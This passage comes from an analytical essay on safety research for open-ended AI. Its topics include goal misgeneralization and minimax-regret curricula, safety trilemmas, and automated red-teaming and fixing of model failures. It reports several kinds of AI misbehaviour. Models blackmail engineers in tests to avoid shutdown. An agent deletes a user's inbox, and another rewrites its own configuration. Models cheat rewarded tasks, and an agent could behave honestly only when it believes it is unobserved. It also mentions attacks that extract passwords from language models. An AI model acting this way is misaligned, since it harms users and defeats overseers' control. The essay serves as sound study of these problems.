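Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a benchmark for quality diversity algorithms such as MAP-Elites, which keep the best solution found in each of many niches. The algorithm would get lists of wanted and unwanted niches, and would have to find high-scoring solutions for all the wanted ones without ever discovering a solution for an unwanted one. In a simpler version for novelty search, the algorithm has to find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. The ban on testing matters outside a simulation, because a real robot may have to crash before anyone learns that its program is unsafe.

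No one seems to have published an attempt at the version with two lists, although somebody may have run something similar under another name. Goal switching would probably make it difficult. Mutants can take over niches far from their parents', so a mutant from almost any niche could fill an unwanted one.

Avoiding everything near the unwanted niches might also block the way to the wanted ones. The microwave oven grew out of radar, which owed much of its early development to the military, so a search that avoided military technology might have missed the oven too. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the algorithm could direct its search using how niches are related in meaning. This would help if similar things had similar origins, but a main lesson of the field is that stepping stones often look nothing like what they lead to.

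They also propose training a controller that receives an exact statement of the desired outcome and chooses the incentives for the search. If even this controller often failed, a person with a vaguer idea of the goal would have little chance of steering it. If the controller succeeded, the designer would still have to state exactly what she wants, which is hard.

### Sudden progress and opaque products

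People can only steer a search if they notice where it is heading before it gets there, and Clune also worries that they might not notice in time. He intends an AI-generating algorithm to set off a runaway process, and somebody might start one unknowingly by combining the right ingredients with enough computing power. He imagines a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep, and wakes up to find that it has created sentient life. In 2019 he thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected to see plenty of progress first, but he did not rule out a sudden large jump.

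The open-ended systems described so far have not behaved like this. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved over a run of about two weeks. This is only mildly reassuring, because Clune is worried about a combination of ingredients that nobody has found yet. A simple precaution is to stop the experiment before going to bed and test what it has produced, but an organisation in a hurry might not do so.

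Clune also expects the product to be a very large black box. He thinks safety depends most on whether people understand the system around the time it becomes powerful, and working it out could take many years longer. Ecoffet and colleagues add that researchers usually fit their methods for looking inside neural networks to particular architectures, and an open-ended search might invent its own. Neuroscientists still haven't reverse-engineered the human brain. The problem is smaller for something like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites ordinary program code around an unchanging language model, because people can read that code if there isn't too much of it.

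### Safety as a minimum specification

Hughes and colleagues organise the risks by how people and AI create knowledge and pass it on to each other. They name five areas.

| Risk area | What could go wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| AI creation and agency | Discoveries have harmful uses, or agents pursue the wrong goals | Safe methods of exploration, penalties for side effects |
| Humans understanding AI creations | Artifacts become too complex for informed oversight | Automated interpretability, systems designed to teach their users |
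| Humans guiding AI creation | People understand the artifacts but have no clear objective to adjust | Human feedback during the search, alerts about unexpected artifacts |
| Human society adapting | Institutions react too slowly, or feedback loops cause something like a stock market flash crash | Governance that can change quickly |
| Emergent risks | Each part is safe but the whole is not | Monitoring, and safety measures that improve as new problems appear |

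They call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system that people would want to build. In their view, a powerful system that still had the problems would not be beneficial, and nobody should be striving to build it. Part of their reasoning is practical. In a field as broad as mathematics, an unguided system might keep proving obscure theorems that nobody needs, so its developers have to learn to steer it before it is much use.

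This gives companies a commercial reason to work on steering, but I would not expect that reason to cover every risk.

A company would notice at once if its system designed only useless proteins, but it would have less reason to check whether a useful protein could also serve as a poison.

The last row of the table is also hard to treat as a specification, which engineers can normally check before they use a machine. Hughes and colleagues think some emergent problems may be impossible to foresee, so the system would have to adapt to them as they arise. Developers could not confirm in advance that it would adapt, so they would have to build at least a small, well-contained version before they knew whether it met the conditions for building it.

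### From novelty to unpredictability

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that open-ended AI is unpredictable by definition, because the novelty condition requires it to keep producing artifacts that are harder to predict. Managing a risk means identifying and assessing possible harms ahead of time, and they conclude that this unpredictability undermines attempts to anticipate whether future artifacts will be safe. Their example is a system that makes a series of scientific discoveries, some of which might help somebody create a dangerous biological agent.

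They treat safety as something that can expire. Let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A does, and let M be what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk of the artifact at that time is

R(A) = E[h(A) | M]

An artifact is acceptably safe if R(A) is no greater than some threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if one future artifact is below the threshold and a still later one is above it:

R(earlier artifact) ≤ ε and R(later artifact) > ε

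Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so the observer already expects the later artifact to be too risky and could plan to stop the search before it appears. It would be much worse if the observer expected a harmless artifact and got a disastrous one. Sheth and colleagues are clearly worried about that case too, but their formula doesn't describe it.

Sheth and colleagues give a parallel formula for alignment and acknowledge that alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs some notion of human values. Harm doesn't follow from them alone either, since a system could write ever more surprising poems without hurting anybody.

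The 2026 paper revises *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, which first appeared in 2025. The new version focuses on agents built from language models and draws on incidents from 2026. Several involve OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their own accounts. In one, an agent had been told to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the program compressed the contents and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting the inbox. The user could not stop it remotely. In another reported case, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

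These incidents are worrying, but neither shows that novelty causes harm. Sheth and colleagues themselves call such agents precursors of open-ended systems. Losing an instruction when memory runs out is a fairly ordinary fault that an engineer could have tested for. The self-modifying agent fits their argument better because it changed the file meant to guide it, but a daily comparison with the original would have revealed the change the next morning.

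### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

A system can be unpredictable without being dangerous, as a chess engine shows. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it does, so very few people can. Nearly everybody can still predict that the engine will beat them. AlphaGo likewise surprised expert Go players and kept beating them.

Under the definition, the observer's loss is high if it measures errors in predicting moves, but low if it measures errors in predicting who wins. A system can therefore produce novel designs endlessly while its effects remain quite predictable. To manage risk, people mostly need to predict the effects.

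Sheth and colleagues point out that a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting behaviour, which open-ended AI lacks. People can predict that the engine will win because its designers chose winning as a fixed objective, so this example supports directed training more than open-ended search.

A checked proof is a better example for open-ended search, because the check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. Suppose a system produces a 500-page proof by a method no mathematician foresaw. A fairly simple program can check that each line follows from the lines before it. If the checker works, people can safely accept the theorem, even if the system that found the proof was hostile or chose its steps by novelty alone. An open-ended search could put every artifact through a check like this and discard whatever failed.

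But the checker only establishes that the theorem is true. If the theorem showed that a fast method could break the encryption banks use, publishing a correct proof of it could be a disaster. Nobody can define a harmless discovery as exactly as mathematicians can define a valid proof.

Agents are harder to check than proofs because an agent that passes every test may later meet a situation no test covered or rewrite its own instructions, while a proof stays the same. Some artifacts also cause harm during the check, such as a robot that has to crash as part of the test. And a search that runs long enough may find and exploit mistakes in the checker, as agents do when they learn to game benchmarks.

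Developers can get some predictability by limiting what a system can affect. Sheth and colleagues recommend restricting its actions in the real world and running it in isolated environments while oversight improves. They also suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. This limits novelty unless the set of safe behaviours grows. If it does, the search could move a long way in small steps, so somebody has to check every addition properly.

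### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues describe a trilemma in which improving any two of an open-ended system's speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off "structural rather than accidental", but they don't prove it. They say it doesn't justify broad limits on creativity while people still don't fully understand safety. They want developers to make the balance explicit and suit it to the use, with freer exploration in art and games than in medicine.

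The trilemma makes most sense as a shortage of capacity to check designs. Suppose a search produces 200 designs a day and its reviewers can properly check only 20. The developers could slow the search to 20 designs a day, which would reduce speed. They could restrict it to small variations on approved designs, which reviewers can check quickly, but that would limit novelty. Or they could release 180 unchecked designs a day, which would be less safe.

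In this example, the trade-off depends on how fast the reviewers work. If better tools let them check 200 designs a day, the developers could keep the same speed and novelty and have more safety. The trilemma is convincing if it means that nobody can maximise all three at once, which is true of most technologies, but less convincing if it means that improving one must worsen another. Car makers can't maximise speed, safety and cheapness together, yet modern cars are both faster and safer than those of 1960. Proof checkers have nearly removed the shortage of reviewing capacity in part of mathematics, and the shortage will probably last longest where people disagree about what counts as harm.

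OpenClaw is again the main real-world example. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, its public registry grew to over 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This shows how quickly an agent's abilities can outgrow its protection. But ordinary software that spreads this fast often has security holes too, so OpenClaw is weak evidence for a trade-off specific to open-endedness. Zhao and colleagues' study provides better evidence of some trade-off, because memories of refusing harmful tasks made its agents safer but worse at harmless tasks.

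### Whether the problems differ in kind

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Ecoffet and colleagues' paper in *Alignment Newsletter #115*. He thought the problems were reasonable to work on, but he expected the work to look very similar to that needed for general AI built through deep reinforcement learning. He thought people would need to solve the same problems, though their difficulty would differ. Sheth and colleagues disagree, and write that the challenges "differ qualitatively" from those of static models or models with bounded tasks.

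The field's proposed remedies mostly support Shah. Hughes and colleagues borrow safe exploration and penalties for side effects from reinforcement learning, where researchers had already studied agents that pursue the wrong goals. Sheth and colleagues also place AI systems on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, and say that several of their risks appear in weaker form in partly adaptive systems, which sounds more like a difference of degree. A safety certificate can stop being valid for any model that keeps learning after its tests, whether or not it searches for novelty.

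The lack of an objective is the best candidate for a difference in kind between open-ended systems and other AI systems. When a reinforcement learning agent misbehaves, its designers can at least try to correct the reward. Hughes and colleagues point out that an open-ended system often has no well-defined objective to correct, and that directing one towards an objective while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem. The difference isn't absolute, since POET rewards agents within each course, and correcting a reward doesn't always correct what an agent has learned to pursue.

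If Shah is right, the third step still holds as a claim about difficulty, and that difficulty could matter a great deal. If the same problem takes twenty years to solve in one kind of system and five in another, a developer who has ten years could solve it only in the second.

Shah was most interested in how environments shape the agents that train in them, and he asked what an environment would need for its agents to become averse to risk. That question and the wall experiment in Flow-Lenia apply equally to directed training. Researchers could change the incentives in the same way in a directed training run and in an open-ended search, repeat each many times with and without the change, and count how often the agents changed in the intended direction. If directed training did clearly better at equal capability, that would be direct evidence for the third step, and the size of the gap would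 indicate how much harder open-ended search is to steer.

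## Whether varied training environments improve alignment

Shah's question assumes that people can shape an agent's goals by choosing its training environments. The best argument against the second step of the claim, which holds that selection favours skill but no particular values, starts from the same idea. An agent trained in a narrow set of environments can earn its reward while pursuing any of several goals, and more varied environments might expose the wrong ones. If so, a system that keeps inventing new environments would improve alignment as a side effect.

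People use "diversity" to mean several things in this debate. Varied training environments, the subject of this section, are the different worlds and tasks in which an agent practises. Varied tests are the different situations in which people look for failures, and they can reveal a problem without removing it. A varied population of agents has members with different skills or goals, and varied human values are people's differing views about what an AI should do. A company could train an agent in a million different games while asking only its own staff what the agent should value, so evidence that one kind of diversity helps doesn't show that the others do.

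### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

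This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favor the first, and the second was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues think this could be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a skilled agent can do a great deal of damage pursuing the wrong goal.

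A program generated varied layouts for the training levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves, but the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level.

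| What varies in training | What the agent tends to learn |
|---|---|
| Very little | Fixed sequences of moves that fail in new levels |
| Enemies and obstacles | To get past obstacles and go right |
| Enemies, obstacles and the coin's position | To get past obstacles and reach the coin |

The middle row is the worrying one. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment among the preconditions for goal misgeneralization, because an agent without robust skills can't competently pursue any goal in a new situation. Variety in training can therefore contribute to goal misgeneralization or help reduce it, depending on what varies.

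A little of the right variety isn't always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

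### Minimax regret

Rare cases can fail to correct an agent's goal because they have little effect on the average score that training maximises. Suppose each coin is worth 10 points and is somewhere other than the far right in 2 per cent of levels. An agent that goes right and misses all of those coins averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8 points, while an agent that always reaches the coin averages 10. Correcting the first agent's goal would therefore add only 0.2 points to its average. This weak signal still helped a lot in CoinRun, but it might not if the unusual levels were rarer or the wrong goal were much easier to learn.

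Regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent gets, distinguishes the unusual levels much more clearly. An agent that goes right has a regret of 0 on the ordinary levels and 10 on the unusual ones. A curriculum that prioritizes high regret will therefore keep replaying the unusual levels. If they made up half of training, going right would average only 5 points.

Minimax regret makes this into an objective. For each policy, one finds the level where it has the most regret, and then one chooses the policy whose worst level is least bad:

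min over π of max over θ of G(π, θ)

Here π is a policy, θ is a level, and G(π, θ) is the regret of that policy on that level. Going right has a worst-case regret of 10, and reaching the coin has a worst-case regret of 0. How often each level occurs doesn't affect the result, so it would be the same even if the coin moved in only one level in a million, provided that something could find that level.

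Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved two theorems about this. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent pursuing the wrong goal there can lose a substantial amount of the intended reward. Because real training is imperfect, they assume only that it gets within a small margin ε of the best possible result.

The first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximises average reward. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as good enough. In the coin example, after dividing the rewards by 10, going right earns an average of 0.98 and the best possible average is 1, so going right counts as good enough with a margin of 0.02. If people use the agent in levels where the coin is never at the end, it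 may earn nothing.

By the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible average reward on any mixture of the levels. This is because a policy that can see which level it is in could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so on any mixture of them. If ε is 0.02, the agent would lose at most 0.02 of reward on average, even if people moved the coin every time.

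The first theorem shows that ordinary training permits misgeneralization, but not that misgeneralization will happen. The second assumes a level generator that always finds the agent's worst level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for a generator that comes close to this, but real generators may not, so the theorem has to be checked against experiments.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their experiments in three simulated mazes, each with a mouse as the agent.

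| Maze | Goal that earns reward | Goal the agent may learn instead | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | The cheese is away from the corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | The cheese and the dish are apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests |

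The share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the trained agents were tested on 256 distinguishing levels. One training method, domain randomization, drew levels at random from the mixture. The other two were forms of unsupervised environment design. Robust prioritized level replay, or PLR, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL does the same but also makes small edits to stored levels, so it can turn one rare, useful level into many.

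Random training led to the wrong goal in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 per cent was enough. Both regret-based methods did better in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, they succeeded at 1 per cent, and some versions needed even fewer distinguishing levels. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact maximum reward for each level, which they calculated by solving the maze. It then performed well in all three mazes, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

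The agents that failed had learned the wrong goal rather than failing to learn. They did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went competently to the corner or the dish, or gathered more keys than they needed.

Training longer on random levels was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, when distinguishing levels were very rare, 1.5 billion steps of random training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. Regret-based training took about twice as long per step, which is far too little to explain the difference.

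These experiments are good evidence against the second step of the claim as a general rule. The reward was the same under every method, and the choice of levels determined which goal the agent learned. Still, the mazes were small, and the researchers had built each one around a single wrong goal they already knew about. When they moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, even some of the better agents failed at particular positions.

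### Levels that the generator misses

The regret-based methods failed most clearly in Keys and Chests. Without the exact best reward for each level, they estimated regret as the highest reward the agent had earned on that level minus its current average. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random training. High rewards are hard to earn by chance on levels with few chests, so the highest recorded reward was probably too low. Estimated regret would then have been too low on the levels that could have corrected the agent.

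In the coin example, an agent that goes right on a level where the coin has moved has a true regret of 10. If it has never picked up the coin there, its best recorded reward and its current average are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0. PAIRED, which compares two agents, can fail in the same way if both have learned to go right, because both get a reward of 0 and the estimated regret is again 0. One lucky success would raise the first agent's estimated regret to nearly 10. This happens in CoinRun, where an agent heading right sometimes bumps into the coin, but it may never happen if the intended goal requires a long series of unusual actions.

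*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how bad estimates can lead a generator to concentrate on tasks where the agent does badly only because of randomness, or to overlook tasks that would have taught the agent something. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, say that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels and that the problem gets worse as environments get larger. Their own measure did better in experiments. But open-ended search needs these estimates to work in ever larger environments, where they are currently weakest.

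PLR and ACCEL also can't help if no distinguishing level ever turns up. PLR only stores levels that have been generated at random. ACCEL worked without any distinguishing levels in the original mixture, but only when its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese to a new position, and a person had to write that kind of edit.

Some environments that would distinguish two agents may be impossible to generate. Suppose one agent is always honest, and another is honest only when it believes it is in a simulation. If the second agent can reliably recognise simulations, the two behave identically in every environment a generator can simulate. More varied simulations would help only if some were realistic enough to fool the second agent.

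### Curricula that seek novelty or difficulty

Much open-ended search doesn't use regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that researchers had not studied goal misgeneralization under curricula that maximise diversity or learnability. They suggest such curricula may help to the extent that they train agents on distinguishing levels.

Whether a search for novelty moves the coin depends on which differences it counts. If it compares levels by the coin's position, it will spread coins widely and soon make going right a bad strategy, without estimating regret. If it compares levels only by their enemies, the coin can stay at the end forever. In a richer game where each level has 50 features and each new level changes one at random, the coin would move in 2 per cent of levels, the same share as in the example above, and most of the variety would not help separate the two goals.

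Choosing levels for suitable difficulty could make alignment worse, because an agent can score low either when a level is too hard or when it is pursuing the wrong goal. POET discards obstacle courses on which its walkers score too low. In CoinRun, a similar rule would discard the levels with a moved coin, because an agent that just moves right scores 0 on them. A curriculum that values each level at p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, would give 0.25 to a level where the agent succeeds half the time and 0 to a level where it always misses the coin. A language model that judges interestingness, as in OMNI, might also dismiss a level with a moved coin as a trivial variation.

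Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested curricula that select the levels with the lowest reward. These curricula filled mostly with impossible levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80 per cent of the stored levels had no route to the cheese under most training mixtures, compared with about 18 per cent of randomly generated levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents trained on them did badly even on ordinary levels.

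The best evidence that varied environments improve alignment is therefore about regret, which, like directed training, requires a stated reward. This evidence supports combining directed training with open-ended search more than it supports searching without an objective.

The order of training may matter as well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers had each agent choose between two objects in 276 different pairs. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent. When the researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would favour in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

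Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as both being crosses, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. A curriculum that starts with thousands of coins on the right might therefore give an agent a preference for the right that later levels only partly remove.

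Brown and Young did not test a regret-based curriculum, though. In these experiments, an old preference did little harm to the agent's performance in the second stage because the maze contained no other object to distract it. A regret-based curriculum would keep returning the agent to levels where the old preference hurt its performance.

### When the reward is wrong

Regret depends on the reward the designers wrote. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these rare cases. If it is, a regret-based curriculum thoroughly trains the agent to make the same mistake.

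For example, suppose the designers of a CoinRun agent want it to avoid harmless animals but forget to penalise it for trampling them. In most levels the animals are far from the agent's path, so an agent that happens to avoid them loses no reward. But if an animal blocks the only way to the coin, avoiding it gives the agent a regret of 10, and the generator replays the level until the agent learns to trample the animal. Random training might not have removed the agent's habit of avoiding animals, because such levels are rare. The second theorem's guarantee applies to the reward as written, even on the levels where that reward differs most from what the designers want.

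*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves related results about honesty. In one example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. "Give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" earn the same reward until a program contains a flaw the engineer can't spot.

The results depend on whether the engineer makes mistakes during training. If the engineer's labels are always right during training but would sometimes be wrong elsewhere, training that doesn't favour one highly capable agent over another may produce an agent that imitates the engineer. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, in a pattern the AI can learn, every agent that is good enough at earning the reward will imitate the engineer, including the mistakes.

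So more variety could do harm here. Adding harder programs to the training set to separate the two goals may bring in programs that the engineer labels wrongly. An agent as capable as the theorem assumes would then be certain to learn the wrong goal, rather than merely at risk of learning it. To prevent this, the engineer would have to get better at finding flaws as the programs got harder. These results apply to training that judges agents only by their behaviour, so they don't rule out methods that look inside a model for signs of what it believes.

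A program can easily check whether a mouse has reached some cheese, but many of the things people want from an AI are much harder to check, such as whether its advice is wise or its explanations are candid. An AI can learn these qualities from varied environments only as well as somebody can recognise them.

### More varied safety training for language models

Language models can have a similar problem with their safety training. If all the training takes place in chats, a model that behaves well only in chats earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios, for instance to stop engineers from shutting them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concludes that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, but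 in the blackmail scenarios the model acted through tools, such as an email account.

The researchers tested variety directly by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to training conversations that mostly contained harmful requests. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were no use for answering them. Models trained on a mixture of the original and modified conversations improved faster on tests that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The detailed results describe the gain as "small but significant", although the introduction describes the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial.

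Other changes to the training data made a larger difference. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which the assistant advised a *user* about an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of test-like transcripts 28 times larger, and the model trained on them did better on a broader assessment of alignment.

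Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how narrow training can fail. Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and it almost stopped blackmailing, but it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from that training. This resembles an agent that learns where the coin usually is instead of learning to seek the coin. Anthropic has since explored a wide range of simulated deployments and still finds concerning behaviour.

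These results support varied safety training, but they aren't evidence that open-ended search would provide it, because Anthropic's researchers decided what good behaviour was and designed the data to teach it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that identical alignment training could also give two models different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand.

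Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, as models did in Anthropic's earlier study of programming tasks. The reward in such environments is itself wrong, and adding more of them would presumably reinforce the cheating.

### The effect on capability

Developers have reasons to want varied environments even if they care nothing about alignment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in one domain significantly improves a language-model agent's performance in that domain but often worsens it in others. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents may learn surface patterns instead of general skills if their environments are too alike. Researchers originally promoted unsupervised environment design as a way to help agents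 learn faster and cope with unfamiliar levels, so a developer who adopts it for safety is likely to get a more capable agent too.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, citing Ngo and colleagues, that a technique could make outcomes worse if it made capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization, because the agent would apply its greater abilities to the wrong goal. They are hopeful about minimax regret because a more capable AI should also be a better level generator, and so better at finding the rare cases that correct an agent's goal. It seems plausible that a more capable generator would be better at finding these cases, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken reward, and might find more ways to train an agent on the mistake.

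Kutasov and colleagues describe a practical version of the problem. AI companies are rapidly adding new kinds of environments to teach their models skills, and they can't assume that the usual safety data will keep generalising as well as it did. The equivalent in CoinRun would be adding new obstacles every week without moving the coin.

The maze experiments give some reason to think that a training method can improve alignment without also improving capability. In both cheese mazes, agents trained with any of the main methods did well on ordinary levels, so the regret-based methods mostly changed what the agents pursued. But those mazes were easy enough for agents to master with every method. In a more complex environment, where agents still had plenty to learn, the same curriculum would probably improve their skills too, and the maze results can't show which effect would be larger.

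## Whether open-ended generation helps find and fix failures

Varying a model's tests is a more modest use of open-endedness than varying its training. Tests can help without giving the model good values, as long as they reveal where it goes wrong so that somebody can correct it. Clune gives this as one of his reasons for working on self-improving AI, arguing that open-ended methods can automatically find surprising capabilities and failures in the most advanced models, which helps people understand and patch the weaknesses. His examples are Automated Capability Discovery, Foundation Model Self-Play and Rainbow Teaming, three systems that he or his colleagues helped to build.

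### Tests written by a model

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one language model, the "scientist", to test another, the "subject". Both can be the same model. The scientist writes families of related tasks as Python code, each with instructions for the subject and a way to score its answers. If a task has a single correct answer, the code checks the subject's response. Otherwise, GPT-4o judges it.

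The system starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and then repeats four steps:

1. The scientist looks at a random sample of the archive and proposes a new task family.
2. It corrects mistakes in its code, checks how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjusts their difficulty.
3. It compares the family with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
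4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The system logs what it consistently solves as a capability and what it consistently fails as a failure mode, and adds the tasks to the archive.

Afterwards, a clustering algorithm groups similar tasks, and the scientist picks out the results an expert would find surprising and writes a report. The search therefore selects for new tasks, and surprise affects only what goes into the report.

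With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about 10 cents each. By the end, about a fifth of proposals still counted as new. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle, but failed to do three arithmetic operations in a row. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog". As scientist, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced 2,873 tasks for the same subject, many of them more abstract.

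Lu and colleagues checked these results with a survey, in which people considered 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. Measured against people's judgements, the automatic judge's scores had an F1 of 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers the judge passed that people also passed) and recall (the share of answers people passed that the judge also passed).

F1 can make a judge look better than it is when most answers are correct. If people passed 80 of 100 answers, a judge that passed all 100 without reading them would have a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.89. GPT-4o succeeded on about 88 per cent of tasks by automatic scoring, so most answers in the survey may also have been correct. For safety, the number of real failures the judge catches matters more, and F1 is a poor measure of that. The judge passed slightly too many answers overall,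 and it agreed with people least on very difficult tasks. It also sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, such as 1 and −2.5 as the solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0.

The failures in these examples, such as forgetting to replace a dog with a cat, come from a lack of skill rather than from pursuing the wrong goal. Lu and colleagues suggest that the method might also reveal a new way around a model's safeguards, which developers could then fix before release, but they don't report finding one. They recommend using the method to supplement existing safety tests, not to replace them.

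### From finding failures to fixing them

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) covers fixing failures as well as finding them. A language model writes programs for two opposing sides, so each side has to keep improving as the other does. In the most successful version, a program joins its side's archive if it is new, and otherwise replaces the most similar program if it performs better. One test was a small safety game called Gandalf, in which attackers try to extract a secret password from a language model and defenders try to protect it. The attackers got past six increasingly strong defences, and the system could then patch the weaknesses it had found. Gandalf is a favourable case for automatic patching, because it is clear whether a password has leaked.

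*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) is the oldest of Clune's three examples and gives the most direct evidence for patching failures. It used a quality diversity search to find many different prompts that exposed weaknesses in language models. Training the models further on these prompts made them more resistant to later attacks without making them worse in general. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, which includes the same work, describes the method as a possible means of open-ended self-improvement with little human involvement. But people had already decided what the models should refuse, and the training made the models follow that decision more reliably.

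Newer methods look for patterns in the failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a fixed number of tests to look for many distinct kinds of recurring error, with enough examples of each. This should be more useful to a developer than a long list of isolated mistakes. The newer method most relevant to values is probably abstractive red-teaming, which Anthropic described in March 2026. It searches for whole categories of user queries that reliably make a model violate its intended character. A developer who knows the category can try to fix all of it at once, if somebody has specified the intended character.

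### Automated researchers and ten known failures

The largest recent experiment in automatic fixing is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A smaller predecessor, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), had already reduced failures such as sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Chen and colleagues tried to fix ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and invasion of privacy.

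For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

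share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero unless the model improves on every one.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods generally did well in Petri audits too, in which another AI invents new scenarios to tempt the model into misbehaving. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The size of the improvement varied a good deal. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, but on sycophancy their best score was 26.4 per cent.

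Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the human ideas closed at most 20 per cent of the gap.

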